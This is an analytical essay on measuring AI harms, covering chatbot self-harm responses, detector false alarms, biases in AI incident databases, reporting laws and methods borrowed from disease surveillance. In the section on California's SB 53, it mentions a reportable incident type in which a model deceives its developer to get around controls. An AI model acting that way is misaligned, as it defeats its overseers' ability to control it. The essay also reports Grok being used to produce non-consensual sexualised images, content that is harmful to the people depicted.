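The trend could still be right if performance on hard tests and in ordinary conversations improved at the same pace. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut substandard responses about self-harm by 65% in actual use, close to the 60% cut that Mengesha and colleagues assumed (from 20% to 8%). The earlier and larger improvement, from 60% to 20% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, has no such support. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired responses from the October model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations, whereas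 the framework's figures imply 87% fewer. With the clinicians' figure, harm per conversation in 2025 would be 70% to 80% of its 2024 level, depending on how good the August model was.

So harm per conversation probably fell, but by less than the headline figure suggests. All these checks depend on data from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing improvement.

Annual totals also hide when the change happened. An analyst who sees only "mitigating" for 2025 would miss both the long rise and the sudden fall. Under the framework's assumptions, undesired responses rose from about 31,000 a week in January 2024 to nearly 150,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 by December. For the first 19 months, harm grew with use and the chatbots got no safer, but then two model updates sharply cut the rate of undesired responses.

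### Coincidences among a billion users

A chatbot can give an undesired response without injuring anyone. To learn whether chatbots cause injuries, people often start with cases in which someone came to harm soon after using one. With enough users, many such cases will occur by coincidence.

Vaccine researchers know this problem because, when millions of people are vaccinated within weeks, some will fall ill soon afterwards for unrelated reasons. In *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013) calculated how often this would happen with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. They expected 7.71 cases per 10 million people by chance in the six weeks after vaccination.

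ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion active users, according to an OpenAI executive quoted in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026). If all of them used it today and had the same background risk, about 925 would develop Guillain-Barré syndrome within six weeks, 22 of them within a day. Two months earlier, when ChatGPT had a billion users, the six-week figure would have been 771. Someone collecting these cases could have reported a 20% rise from user growth alone, even though nobody suspects chatbots of causing the disease.

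More common misfortunes produce far more coincidences. If, for illustration, 10 in every 100,000 users died by suicide each year, about 2,300 would die each week. The timing of a death is therefore very weak evidence that a chatbot contributed to it. A transcript in which the chatbot encouraged the person is much stronger evidence, because it shows how the chatbot may have contributed.

To find an excess, an analyst compares the observed cases with

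**expected coincidences = users × background rate × length of the window**

If a chatbot raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome by 10%, there would be about 1,018 cases in six weeks instead of 925. The standard deviation is about 30, so complete medical records would probably reveal the difference. If a database captured one case in a hundred, the same increase would add about one case to an expected nine, and nobody would notice. A recorded total below 925 wouldn't show that the chatbot was safe either, since most cases would be missing from the database.

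The analyst should fix the window in advance, because a longer window includes more coincidental cases. For people aged 65 and over in Japan, *The background occurrence of selected clinical conditions* gives eight or nine expected cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome within a day of vaccination, about 60 within a week and about 250 within a month. *RSV Vaccination Programme for Older Adults*, a Scottish study, used a 28-day window for most conditions but only seven days for seizures, because any seizures caused by a vaccine would follow it quickly.

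It also helps to work out beforehand what a real effect would look like. In *Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario*, Deeks, Lim and colleagues (2011) set out to estimate how many background cases to expect during the province's 2009 swine flu vaccination campaign, and how many extra cases to expect if the vaccine caused the disease.

Chatbots are harder to study than vaccines because someone who uses one every day is always within a day of the last conversation. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, so those who discuss suicide with one would probably have a higher death rate than the general population even if the chatbot helped them. A fairer comparison would follow people with similar conversations who happened to get different models, such as those just before and just after a company changed its default. If the old model was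 causing deaths, the death rate should fall more after the switch than it does among similar people whose chatbot stayed the same.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Companies can't read billions of conversations by hand, so they use automated detectors to flag the harmful ones. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless ones it doesn't flag.

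Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among a million conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, about 0.9%, are correct. Many people would guess 90% or more because they overlook how rare the harm is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

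A count of alarms therefore mostly measures the detector's mistakes:

| What changes | Correct alarms | False alarms | Total alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| Harm doubles | 180 | 9,998 | 10,178 | 1.8% |
| Specificity falls to 98% | 90 | 19,998 | 20,088 | 0.4% |
| Specificity rises to 99.9% | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8.3% |

Total alarms rise by less than 1% when harm doubles, but they almost double when specificity falls from 99% to 98%, which looks like a surge in harm. Even a fall to 98.9% would add about eleven times as many alarms as a real doubling of harm. New slang, a different mix of users or an update to the detector could easily lower specificity by that much.

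OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that small differences in measurement can greatly alter its figures for rare conversations. It doesn't publish error rates for the detector behind the 0.15% estimate. If those rates were known, an analyst could correct the estimate:

**true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)**

The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity. If the 0.15% was an uncorrected share of users flagged by a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the true share would be about 0.06%. If the specificity were 99.85%, false alarms alone would explain the 0.15%.

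Companies can guard against a false surge by running the old and new versions of a detector on the same conversations before switching. This reveals the effect of changes in the software but not of changes in how people write, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of alarms by hand in each period. In the example, a sample of 1,000 alarms would contain about nine real cases, or 18 if harm had doubled, and chance could easily produce or hide a gap that small. With 3,000 alarms from each period, the counts would be 27 and 53, which is usually enough to detect the doubling.

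## How reporting distorts the record

An automated detector is only one of the places where a harm can drop out of the count. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: the harm is there for someone to notice.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone writes it down, and the record survives.
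4. Disclosure: the record reaches somebody who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The reporting probability is the share of harmful events that get through all six, so modest losses at each one compound. Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen in a year.

| Filter | Events left if each filter passes 70% | Events left if each filter passes 80% |
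|---|---|---|
| Detection | 700 | 800 |
| Attribution | 490 | 640 |
| Recording | 343 | 512 |
| Disclosure | 240 | 410 |
| Capture | 168 | 328 |
| Scope | 118 | 262 |

A fairly small improvement at every stage more than doubles the count, from 118 to 262, though nobody has come to any more harm.

Real filters are much less even across types of incident. A fatal robotaxi crash that a regulator investigates passes nearly all of them. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

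People can miss harms even when they are looking for them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Attributing a harm to AI can take years. A patient had a stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023, but the AIID added an entry about the alleged role of an AI-enabled navigation system only in mid-2026. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found official responses from developers or deployers for only 5.8% of the incidents added since the AIID began tracking responses in 2023. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) noted that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025.

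### Constant bias and changing bias

A database that records one harmful event in ten is a poor guide to the amount of harm, but it can still be a good guide to the trend:

**later count ÷ earlier count = (later harm ÷ earlier harm) × (later reporting probability ÷ earlier reporting probability)**

If the reporting probability stays at 10%, the last ratio is 1 and the counts rise as fast as the harm. This is why Mengesha and colleagues trust comparisons between periods more than absolute numbers. But a change in the reporting probability affects the counts in the same way as a change in harm, so the counts alone can't distinguish the two.

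Even a constant bias can distort a total that combines several kinds of harm. Suppose a database always records half of all robotaxi crashes and 1% of chatbot harms. With 100 crashes and 10,000 chatbot harms, it has 150 entries. The total rises to 200 if crashes double, adding 100 harmful events. It also rises to 200 if chatbot harms grow by half, adding 5,000. So when the bias is constant, the trend is reliable only if the analyst looks at one kind of harm at a time.

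### Biases that change

Press attention is probably the part of reporting that changes most. In years when editors want stories about AI going wrong, databases will record more incidents. In late November 2026 the OECD noted that incidents seemed to be getting more coverage but had fallen as a share of all AI news. The share may have fallen only because business news about AI grew.

A few prolific submitters can shift the record by themselves. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people, mostly current or former editors, had submitted hundreds of reports to the AIID, while most contributors had submitted one.

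The effect shows in the entries for robotaxis, delivery robots and other machines in the physical world. Atherton put seven of the entries added between February and April 2026 in this group, and 18 of those added in the next three months. At least 13 of the 18 events took place before May, two of them in 2023, so the rise in entries doesn't establish a rise in events, even though it looks significant by the shortcut for comparing two counts (z = 11 ÷ √25 = 2.2). Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors were researching at the time.

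The groups changed between those two roundups. The earlier one lists 7 failures of AI agents and 5 cybersecurity cases separately, while the later one combines both kinds in a single group of 11. Someone who compared only the groups with "agentic" in their names would see a rise from 7 to 11, although the combined total fell from 12 to 11.

Automatic rules can have similar effects. The OECD's software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may file articles about one event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart. If more AI harms end in lawsuits, with coverage spread over years, the same number of harms will produce more entries.

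Adding a source can change a series even more. Surfshark, a privacy software company, combined the AIID with data from Resemble.AI and found 580 deepfake incidents in the first half of 2025, against 150 in all of 2024. The AIID alone had 179 for the whole of 2025, according to Cybernews figures reported by TechRound. At least 400 of the 580 must have come from the other source or from a different way of counting. The near-fourfold rise may be due more to growth in that source than to an increase in deepfakes.

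Some incidents are added to the AIID late, so its counts for the most recent period are too low. The Cybernews analysis reported 346 AIID incidents for 2025, and Stanford HAI later reported 362. The extra 16 had already happened when the first total was published, but they weren't in the database yet. Adding past events to the database later is called backfilling, and it has continued. At least 37 of the entries added between May and July 2026 describe events from 2025. If the 362 included none of them, the 2025 total had reached at least 399 by the end of July.

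The three totals are 48%, 55% and 71% higher than Stanford HAI's count of 233 for 2024. None of these comparisons is quite fair, because editors keep finding incidents from 2024 too. It would be better to compare each year's total as it stood at the same point, such as the following March. Epidemiologists also correct recent counts by estimating how many reports have yet to arrive.

Habituation works against the other biases, because common harms stop being news. If deepfake scams become ten times as common and the chance that each one gets into the database falls from 10% to 1%, the count doesn't change. Coverage can also peak while a harm is new and fade as it spreads, making the data look like a crisis followed by a recovery.

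Editors also begin to group cases. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of people without their consent. The AIID has one main entry for the episode, Incident 1329. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 6,700 such images an hour at the peak. McGregor told a workshop at NIST, the American standards agency, in May 2026 that misuse was "approaching an infinity". Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data for harms this common, because counting incidents one at a time no longer works.

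### How a blog post became a study

On 2 February 2026, Atherton published a commentary on the 108 entries that the AIID had added in the previous three months. Its first theme was headed "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". About 40 of the 108 titles use the word "deepfake", but the batch covered many kinds of incident, including a robotaxi that ran over a cat and a prank order for 18,000 cups of water at a Taco Bell drive-through. Some of the events were old, including one from 2020.

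Four days later, Nawrocki (2026) wrote in *Staying on Guard Against the Growing Use of Deepfakes* that the database had documented "more than a hundred separate deepfake incidents" between November and January. That is roughly the number of new entries of all kinds. On 9 February, TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) credited "a study by the AI Incident Database" with finding that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale. The Guardian also reported on the analysis that month, according to Atherton's next roundup.

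An editor had described the themes in one batch of entries, without measuring a rate or comparing them with an earlier period, so this was not a study in the usual sense. The later articles add little evidence beyond the news stories that the AIID had already collected, though deepfake fraud may well have become an industry. The articles may also raise future counts, because journalists who read that deepfake fraud is booming are more likely to write about the next case, and the AIID's contributors are then more likely to submit it.

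### Reporting laws as filters

Reporting laws also filter the record, because companies don't have to report incidents below a certain threshold. The thresholds and most of the deadlines in the table come from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. New York's 72-hour deadline comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
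|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Rules for high-risk systems delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models (the largest, most capable ones) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
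| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents, under California's definition | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The European delay comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is not in that chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the delayed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Article 73 will therefore probably produce few reports before December 2027.

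Chatbots may come under the reporting rules by another route. The EU's AI Office now supervises systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model and will receive reports of serious incidents, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that a new Article 75(1a) applies Article 73's deadlines and fines to these reports. Such duties are rare in the 20 jurisdictions the mapping study covers, which exclude the United States and China. Of its 105 records on incident reporting, 27 are provisions that require or recommend reporting and 78 are confirmed gaps.

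California's threshold is high. Three of its four types of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which Gomez and colleagues describe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The fourth type requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it.

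The Hugging Face breach was one of the most important AI incidents of the year, but a count of California's mandatory reports would have missed it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, notes that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

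GovAI wants the laws to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to trace an AI agent to whoever runs it, rules on which data developers must keep, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would also have to plan fixes, and someone would check that they had made them. Most of these changes would make the record more useful, but they would also make it larger, and an analyst who didn't account for the new rules could mistake that growth for a rise in harm.

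Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU and California for judging each incident alone. One fake image from Grok might score 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity and so never meet a threshold for severe harm, although millions together would score 4 or 5. EU rules for banks, by contrast, require them to combine technology failures that share a root cause. For continuous harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, Gomez and colleagues propose raising an alarm when the rate, severity or distribution of harm departs abnormally from a baseline. This would be a direct test for a new risk regime, but companies would first have to define their categories in the same way, which they don't yet do.

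A legal duty can also discourage reporting. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. They add that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often can't observe incidents involving those models. If users moved from company-run chatbots to downloaded models, developers might report fewer incidents even if harm stayed the same.

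### Why a new duty makes the count jump

Suppose AI companies have 100 serious incidents a year and voluntarily report ten of them. A law that requires reporting takes effect on 1 January, and that year they report 70. Comparing the two years' counts gives z = 60 ÷ √80 = 6.7, and a changepoint test on monthly counts would put a break at the start of January. Companies are having as many incidents as before, but the probability that an incident is reported has risen from 10% to 70%.

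The incident count for the first year of mandatory reporting may be too high. Companies that fear fines and are unsure where the reporting threshold lies may report doubtful cases and submit a backlog of old ones. Reports fall as their lawyers learn the rules, and the drop looks like an improvement in safety.

Analysts can at least prepare for the new reporting duties that begin in January 2027 in New York and in December 2027 and August 2028 in the EU. The best way to prepare is to keep counting by the old method for a year or two after each duty begins. If the old series stays level while the new one jumps, the law is the likely cause. The public may not see the jump, because neither the American laws nor the EU's require authorities to publish the reports, as Mengesha and colleagues point out.

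### Separating reporting from reality

One check is to count only harms, such as deaths, that are too grave to be likely to go unrecorded. If total entries double while deaths stay level, better reporting of minor incidents is a plausible explanation, but a real rise in minor harms would look the same. Deaths are also rare, so even a real doubling from five to ten gives a z-score of only 1.3, which is too low to rule out chance. And officials may record a death without anyone connecting it to AI. After news stories about chatbots and suicide, more families may check a relative's conversations, which would raise the recorded number of chatbot-linked deaths even if the danger hadn't changed. Fatal robotaxi crashes suit this check better because AI's involvement is obvious.

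Analysts can also compare the harm in question with a category that should not have changed, such as errors by an old system whose use has stayed steady. If recorded agent incidents triple while the comparison category doubles, reporting has probably doubled and the actual number of agent incidents has risen by about half. This works only if incidents in both categories are reported and recorded in the same way. Journalists fascinated by AI agents may ignore an old licence-plate reader, and the comparison will then miss the extra attention paid to agents. The analyst should also pick the comparison category before seeing its counts.

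Capture–recapture estimates the number of incidents that nobody recorded. Ecologists use it to count fish, and epidemiologists use it to find out how many cases a disease register has missed. It requires two independent lists:

**estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both lists**

Suppose that list A has 60 incidents, list B has 40, and 12 are on both. List A contains 12 of list B's 40, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, there must be 200. The next year both lists double in length, and the overlap shows why:

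| | List A | List B | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60 | 40 | 12 | 200 |
| Second year, if reporting has improved | 120 | 80 | 48 | 200 |
| Second year, if harm has doubled | 120 | 80 | 24 | 400 |

The first-year estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 115 to 285, because it depends on an overlap of only 12. A bigger problem is that AI incident lists are rarely independent. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD monitor draw on largely the same news, so an incident on one is more likely to be on the other. If this raised the first year's overlap from 12 to 24, the estimate would fall to 100, half the true number. Duplicates also cause errors, as do matches the analyst misses because two entries describe one event differently. Incidents that never reach the press can't be on either list, so the method can't count them. A news database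 and a set of hospital records would make a better pair than two news databases.

The last check is to re-code old records under one rule, so that a change of definition can't create a trend. The MIT AI Risk Repository already does this for the AIID with its language-model classifier. An analyst could also apply one definition of an agent failure to both of Atherton's 2026 batches, in place of the two sets of groups. But older reports may leave out details that nobody thought important at the time, such as whether a system acted without supervision, in which case the classifier will find too few early cases. Re-coding also can't add incidents that never entered the record. Finding those requires searching back through the original logs, as AI companies did in 2026, which is possible only if the companies have kept the logs.

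## Methods borrowed from disease and drug-safety surveillance

Health agencies have worked with unreliable counts for much longer than AI researchers have. They hear only about the patients whom doctors notice, diagnose and report, often weeks late, and they still have to decide whether a rise is an outbreak. They begin with a case definition, a fixed rule for what counts as a case. For a flu-like illness, the rule might be a fever of at least 38°C and a cough, both starting within the past ten days. They then estimate how many cases would meet that definition if nothing had changed.

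### The Farrington algorithm

The best-known way to do this is the Farrington algorithm, which British health officials have used since the 1990s. Zareie, Poorolajal and colleagues (2023), in *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, describe how it works. To check week 26 of this year for an outbreak, the software takes these steps:

1. It collects the counts for weeks 23 to 29 in each of the past five years, which gives 35 baseline weeks.
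2. It fits a trend to the logarithm of those counts and measures their overdispersion.
3. It gives less weight to baseline weeks with unusually high counts, which were probably outbreaks, and fits the trend again.
4. It drops the trend if it isn't statistically significant, and refits.
5. It predicts this week's count and sets a threshold that the count would rarely exceed if nothing had changed.
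6. It calculates an exceedance score and gives an alarm if the score is 1 or more.

The score is

**exceedance score = (observed count − expected count) ÷ (threshold − expected count)**

If the expected count is 10, the variance is twice the mean, and we accept at most one false alarm in 200 weeks, the threshold is 24. A week with 22 cases scores (22 − 10) ÷ (24 − 10), or 0.86. A week with 27 cases scores 1.21 and raises an alarm. An analyst who assumed Poisson counts would have set the threshold at 19 and investigated the week with 22 cases.

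The third step keeps old outbreaks from hiding new ones. Without it, a big outbreak in June 2023 would raise the threshold every June until 2028.

A newer version, Farrington Flexible, uses all the weeks in the past five years and adds a seasonal pattern. In simulations that Zareie and colleagues summarise, it gave alarms in 1% of weeks without an outbreak and detected 43% of outbreaks. Only 58% of its alarms were real, because quiet weeks are much more common than outbreaks. The original version detected 57% of outbreaks, but 45% of its alarms were real. Epidemiologists therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

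A large AI company could run the algorithm on weekly complaints about problems such as wrong medical advice. It is much less suitable for disasters. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* notes that the software sets the score to zero in some cases where the data are very sparse, so a harm that occurs twice a year might never trigger an alarm. The baseline also moves, so if a harm doubles permanently, the higher counts gradually fill the five-year window and the alarms stop, even though the harm has not declined.

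Few AI products have existed in the same form for five years. British officials also lacked a long baseline in 2020, because COVID-19 was new. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) explains how the UK Health Security Agency cut the baseline to 42 days and ran the algorithm daily for 316 local areas. The agency marked an area red if cases exceeded the threshold on at least two of the latest 14 days, or exceeded the expected count on at least 12 of them.

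At first the agency adjusted for the number of tests as a measure of exposure. In March 2021, schools began testing healthy pupils regularly. The number of tests shot up and then fell back, and many areas turned red. Suppose that 10,000 tests a day find 100 cases, and then half of the testing stops. The model predicts 50 cases, but the people who stopped taking tests were mostly healthy, so the remaining tests still find nearly 100 and the software gives an alarm. The agency dropped the adjustment. A chatbot company that divided harms by conversations could get the same kind of false alarm if millions of casual users left.

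Simms and colleagues could measure the forecast errors but not how many real outbreaks the algorithm detected, because no independent list of outbreaks existed. Most AI harms also lack an independent list of real cases.

### Nowcasting

Nowcasting corrects recent counts for reports that haven't arrived yet. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version. The analyst arranges past reports by event date and reporting delay, estimates what share usually arrives after each delay, and divides each incomplete count by the share expected by now.

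Suppose that 40% of AI incidents usually enter a database in the month they happen, 30% a month later, 20% two months later and 10% three months later. At the end of June, the records look like this:

| Month of event | Added that month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Recorded so far | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| April | 4 | 3 | 2 | | 9 | 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 |
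| May | 4 | 3 | | | 7 | 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10 |
| June | 6 | | | | 6 | 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 |

The recorded totals fall every month, but the estimates are level until June and then rise by half. The June estimate is unreliable because it depends on six entries. To find out how unreliable such estimates are, Johnson and colleagues repeat the calculation for past dates and compare the results with the final totals.

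Nowcasting assumes that reporting delays stay the same. If editors had worked faster in June and added 60% of that month's incidents immediately, six entries would imply a total of ten, which would not be a rise. Changing delays are a serious problem for the AI Incident Database, where editors sometimes add batches of events that are years old. Nowcasting works better for a company's complaints or a regulator's mandatory reports, where deadlines keep the delays fairly regular.

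### Sentinel sites

Agencies can also monitor a disease without trying to count every case. *The Past, Present, and Future of Public Health Surveillance* defines sentinel surveillance as an arrangement in which a small group of clinics or hospitals agrees to report every case of a particular disease. Most cases elsewhere go uncounted, but the reporting probability at the chosen sites is high and fairly steady.

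During the COVID-19 pandemic, some countries ran sentinel sites while also trying to record every case. *A Comparative Analysis of Universal and Sentinel Surveillance Data for Coronavirus Disease* (Redondo-Bravo, Zureick and colleagues, 2025) compared the two systems in Argentina, Chile and Mexico, where sentinel sites made up 5.8%, 1.1% and 7.6% of reporting sites, respectively. Of 21 measures, such as weekly hospital admissions, 17 had a correlation of at least 0.66 between the two systems.

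Most of the failures were in places with very few sites. Argentina had three sentinel hospitals, and their death counts had a correlation of only 0.41 with the national figures and lagged them by five weeks. In Chile, where 1% of outpatient clinics took part, the correlation for outpatient cases was 0.09.

An AI version might recruit 200 hospitals, banks and schools to record every suspected AI harm under one case definition. A bank could log every voice-cloning fraud its customers reported, including those too ordinary for the news. Such a panel would be one of the cheapest ways to improve the record. Publicity would still have some effect on the counts. *Comparing the similarity and difference of three influenza surveillance systems in China* warns that visits to sentinel hospitals can rise because people have read about flu. The panel would also miss most disasters, which are unlikely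 to happen at one of the 200 sites.

### Microcephaly in Brazil

In the second half of 2015, doctors in Brazil began to report many newborns with microcephaly, an unusually small head that often means the brain has not developed properly. A few months earlier, laboratories had detected the Zika virus in patients with an unexplained rash, especially in the north-east. Zika was a real new cause of harm, but Brazil's baseline for microcephaly was also far too low, and thousands of health workers had just started looking for cases.

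Brazil recorded 147 cases of microcephaly in 2014, or about 0.5 per 10,000 births. The average rate in other countries was about ten times higher, according to Schmidt (2016) in *Erratum*, so Brazilian hospitals had probably missed most cases for years. Between October 2015 and November 2016 they reported 10,276 suspected cases, according to *Zika virus infection and congenital anomalies in the Americas*. When that paper was written, investigators had confirmed 2,189 of them as microcephaly or other brain abnormalities that suggested an infection in the womb, and were still investigating 3,113.

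The size of the rise depends on which numbers we compare:

| | Cases in 14 months | Compared with Brazil's 2014 rate | Compared with the rate in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 10,276 | 60 times | 6 times |
| Confirmed | 2,189 | 13 times | 1.3 times |

The figure of 1.3 is too low, because many cases were still open and confirmed cases had to look like the result of an infection. But someone with only these totals could have argued that Brazil had just discovered its normal rate of microcephaly.

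The case definition also kept changing. According to *Congenital brain abnormalities during a Zika virus epidemic in Salvador, Brazil*, from 17 November 2015 hospitals had to report full-term babies with a head circumference of 33 cm or less. The health ministry lowered the limit to 32 cm on 12 December and switched to international growth charts in March 2016. *High Background Congenital Microcephaly in Rural Guatemala* shows how much the definition affects the count. Among roughly 300 infants, there were 125 suspected cases under Brazil's original rule, 48 under its replacement, and one under the strictest rule in the study.

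Even the 32 cm rule produced mostly false alarms. *Risk of microcephaly after Zika virus infection in Brazil, 2015 to 2016* cites a specificity of 93.8%, estimated from a small series of cases. If that figure is roughly right, hospitals applying the rule to all of Brazil's nearly three million annual births would have reported about 180,000 babies without microcephaly each year. They reported far fewer, so the count depended heavily on which hospitals measured heads carefully and sent in the results.

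Brazil also searched for old cases when it opened a national register in November 2015, asking hospitals to include babies born earlier (*Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Population Risk of Congenital Microcephaly in Pernambuco State*). This filled gaps but made the new register grow faster. Soares de Araújo, Regis and colleagues (2016) ran a better look-back search in *Microcephaly in north-east Brazil*. They asked nurses at 21 maternity centres to find the head measurements of one in ten babies born between 2012 and 2015, and applied the same three definitions to every year. A search like this can reveal an under-recorded baseline because the nurses wrote down the measurements before anyone was worried about Zika.

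Evidence about the cause settled the question. Health centres in the city of Salvador had tracked the rash illness since early 2015, and *Time Lags between Exanthematous Illness Attributed to Zika Virus, Guillain-Barré Syndrome* compared its timing with that of microcephaly. Suspected microcephaly peaked 30 to 33 weeks after the rash did, as expected if infection early in pregnancy caused it. In Recife, laboratory tests confirmed Zika infection in 13 of 32 newborns with microcephaly and in none of 62 newborns without it. Pathologists also found the virus in the brains of affected babies. In April 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concluded that Zika was a cause of microcephaly.

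The Recife comparison didn't need a correct baseline or a complete count. Publicity can lead a hospital to report more babies, but it doesn't affect whether those babies have antibodies in their blood. Researchers could make a similar comparison for chatbots, using the conversations of people who came to harm and those of similar people who didn't. Reviewers would grade the chatbot's replies without knowing who was harmed.

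### Finding a signal without knowing exposure

Drug regulators often receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took the drug. They get around this by comparing reports with other reports. Suppose that a regulator has 200 reports about a new drug, 30 of which mention liver damage, and 1,000 reports about all other drugs, 50 of which do:

| | Liver damage | Other side effects | All reports |
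|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is

**(30 ÷ 200) ÷ (50 ÷ 1,000) = 15% ÷ 5% = 3**

Liver damage makes up three times as large a share of reports for the new drug as for other drugs, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 4.6. A common rule is to investigate when there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Here the chi-squared statistic is about 27.

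If twice as many people take the new drug next year, or doctors become twice as likely to report every side effect of that drug, both the 30 and the 200 should double and the ratio stays at 3. The ratio is therefore useful when exposure is unknown.

Publicity about one drug and one side effect does distort the ratio. Suppose a newspaper links the new drug to liver damage and the number of such reports doubles to 60, while nothing else changes. The new drug now has 230 reports, 26% of them about liver damage, and the ratio rises to 5.2. If the newspaper had written about liver damage from medicines in general, and such reports had doubled for every drug, the ratio would have fallen slightly, to 2.7. Regulators can therefore check for distortion by recalculating the ratio using only the reports that arrived before the story.

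The ratio can also mislead when the new drug gets no publicity. If the manufacturer eliminates most of the drug's other side effects, so that liver damage accounts for 30 of 100 reports instead of 30 of 200, the ratio doubles to 6 even though liver damage is no more common. If a scandal over an older drug brings in another 150 reports of liver damage, the comparison share rises to 17% and the ratio falls to 0.9, which hides the problem with the new drug.

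For AI, the method would work best inside one company that offers several models through the same app with the same complaint button. If encouragement of self-harm made up 15% of complaints about a new model and 5% of complaints about the others, someone should read those conversations. The company also knows how many conversations each model has, so it should calculate the rate of these complaints per conversation. An outside regulator that received complaints but no usage figures would rely more on the ratio of the two percentages.

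It would work much less well on public incident databases. Booth reported in TIME that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. These incidents have no row in the table. Victims of a deepfake scam usually know which social network they saw it on but not which program made it. A company that makes its output easy to trace would also look worse. ElevenLabs offers a tool that it says can recognise audio made with its software, so investigators can link a cloned voice to ElevenLabs more easily than to a competitor with no such tool.

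Users also choose AI models for different purposes. A companion chatbot will have a larger share of complaints about emotional dependence than a coding assistant, even if it handles lonely users better, so it should be compared with other companion chatbots. The model behind an AI product's name can also change overnight, whereas a pill sold under the same name normally contains the same drug as last year. Reports therefore need the date and exact version, or the table will mix several models in one row.

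### Six phases of AI incidents

Abraham and colleagues made the most thorough attempt so far to apply disease surveillance to AI. Instead of estimating how risky a technology is, they try to classify each kind of harm into one of six phases, as health agencies did with COVID-19 when case counts were unreliable:

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
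| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and the rate is very low |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

Each phase is meant to suggest a response. For example, a regulator might only monitor a rare harm but investigate one that is expanding rapidly.

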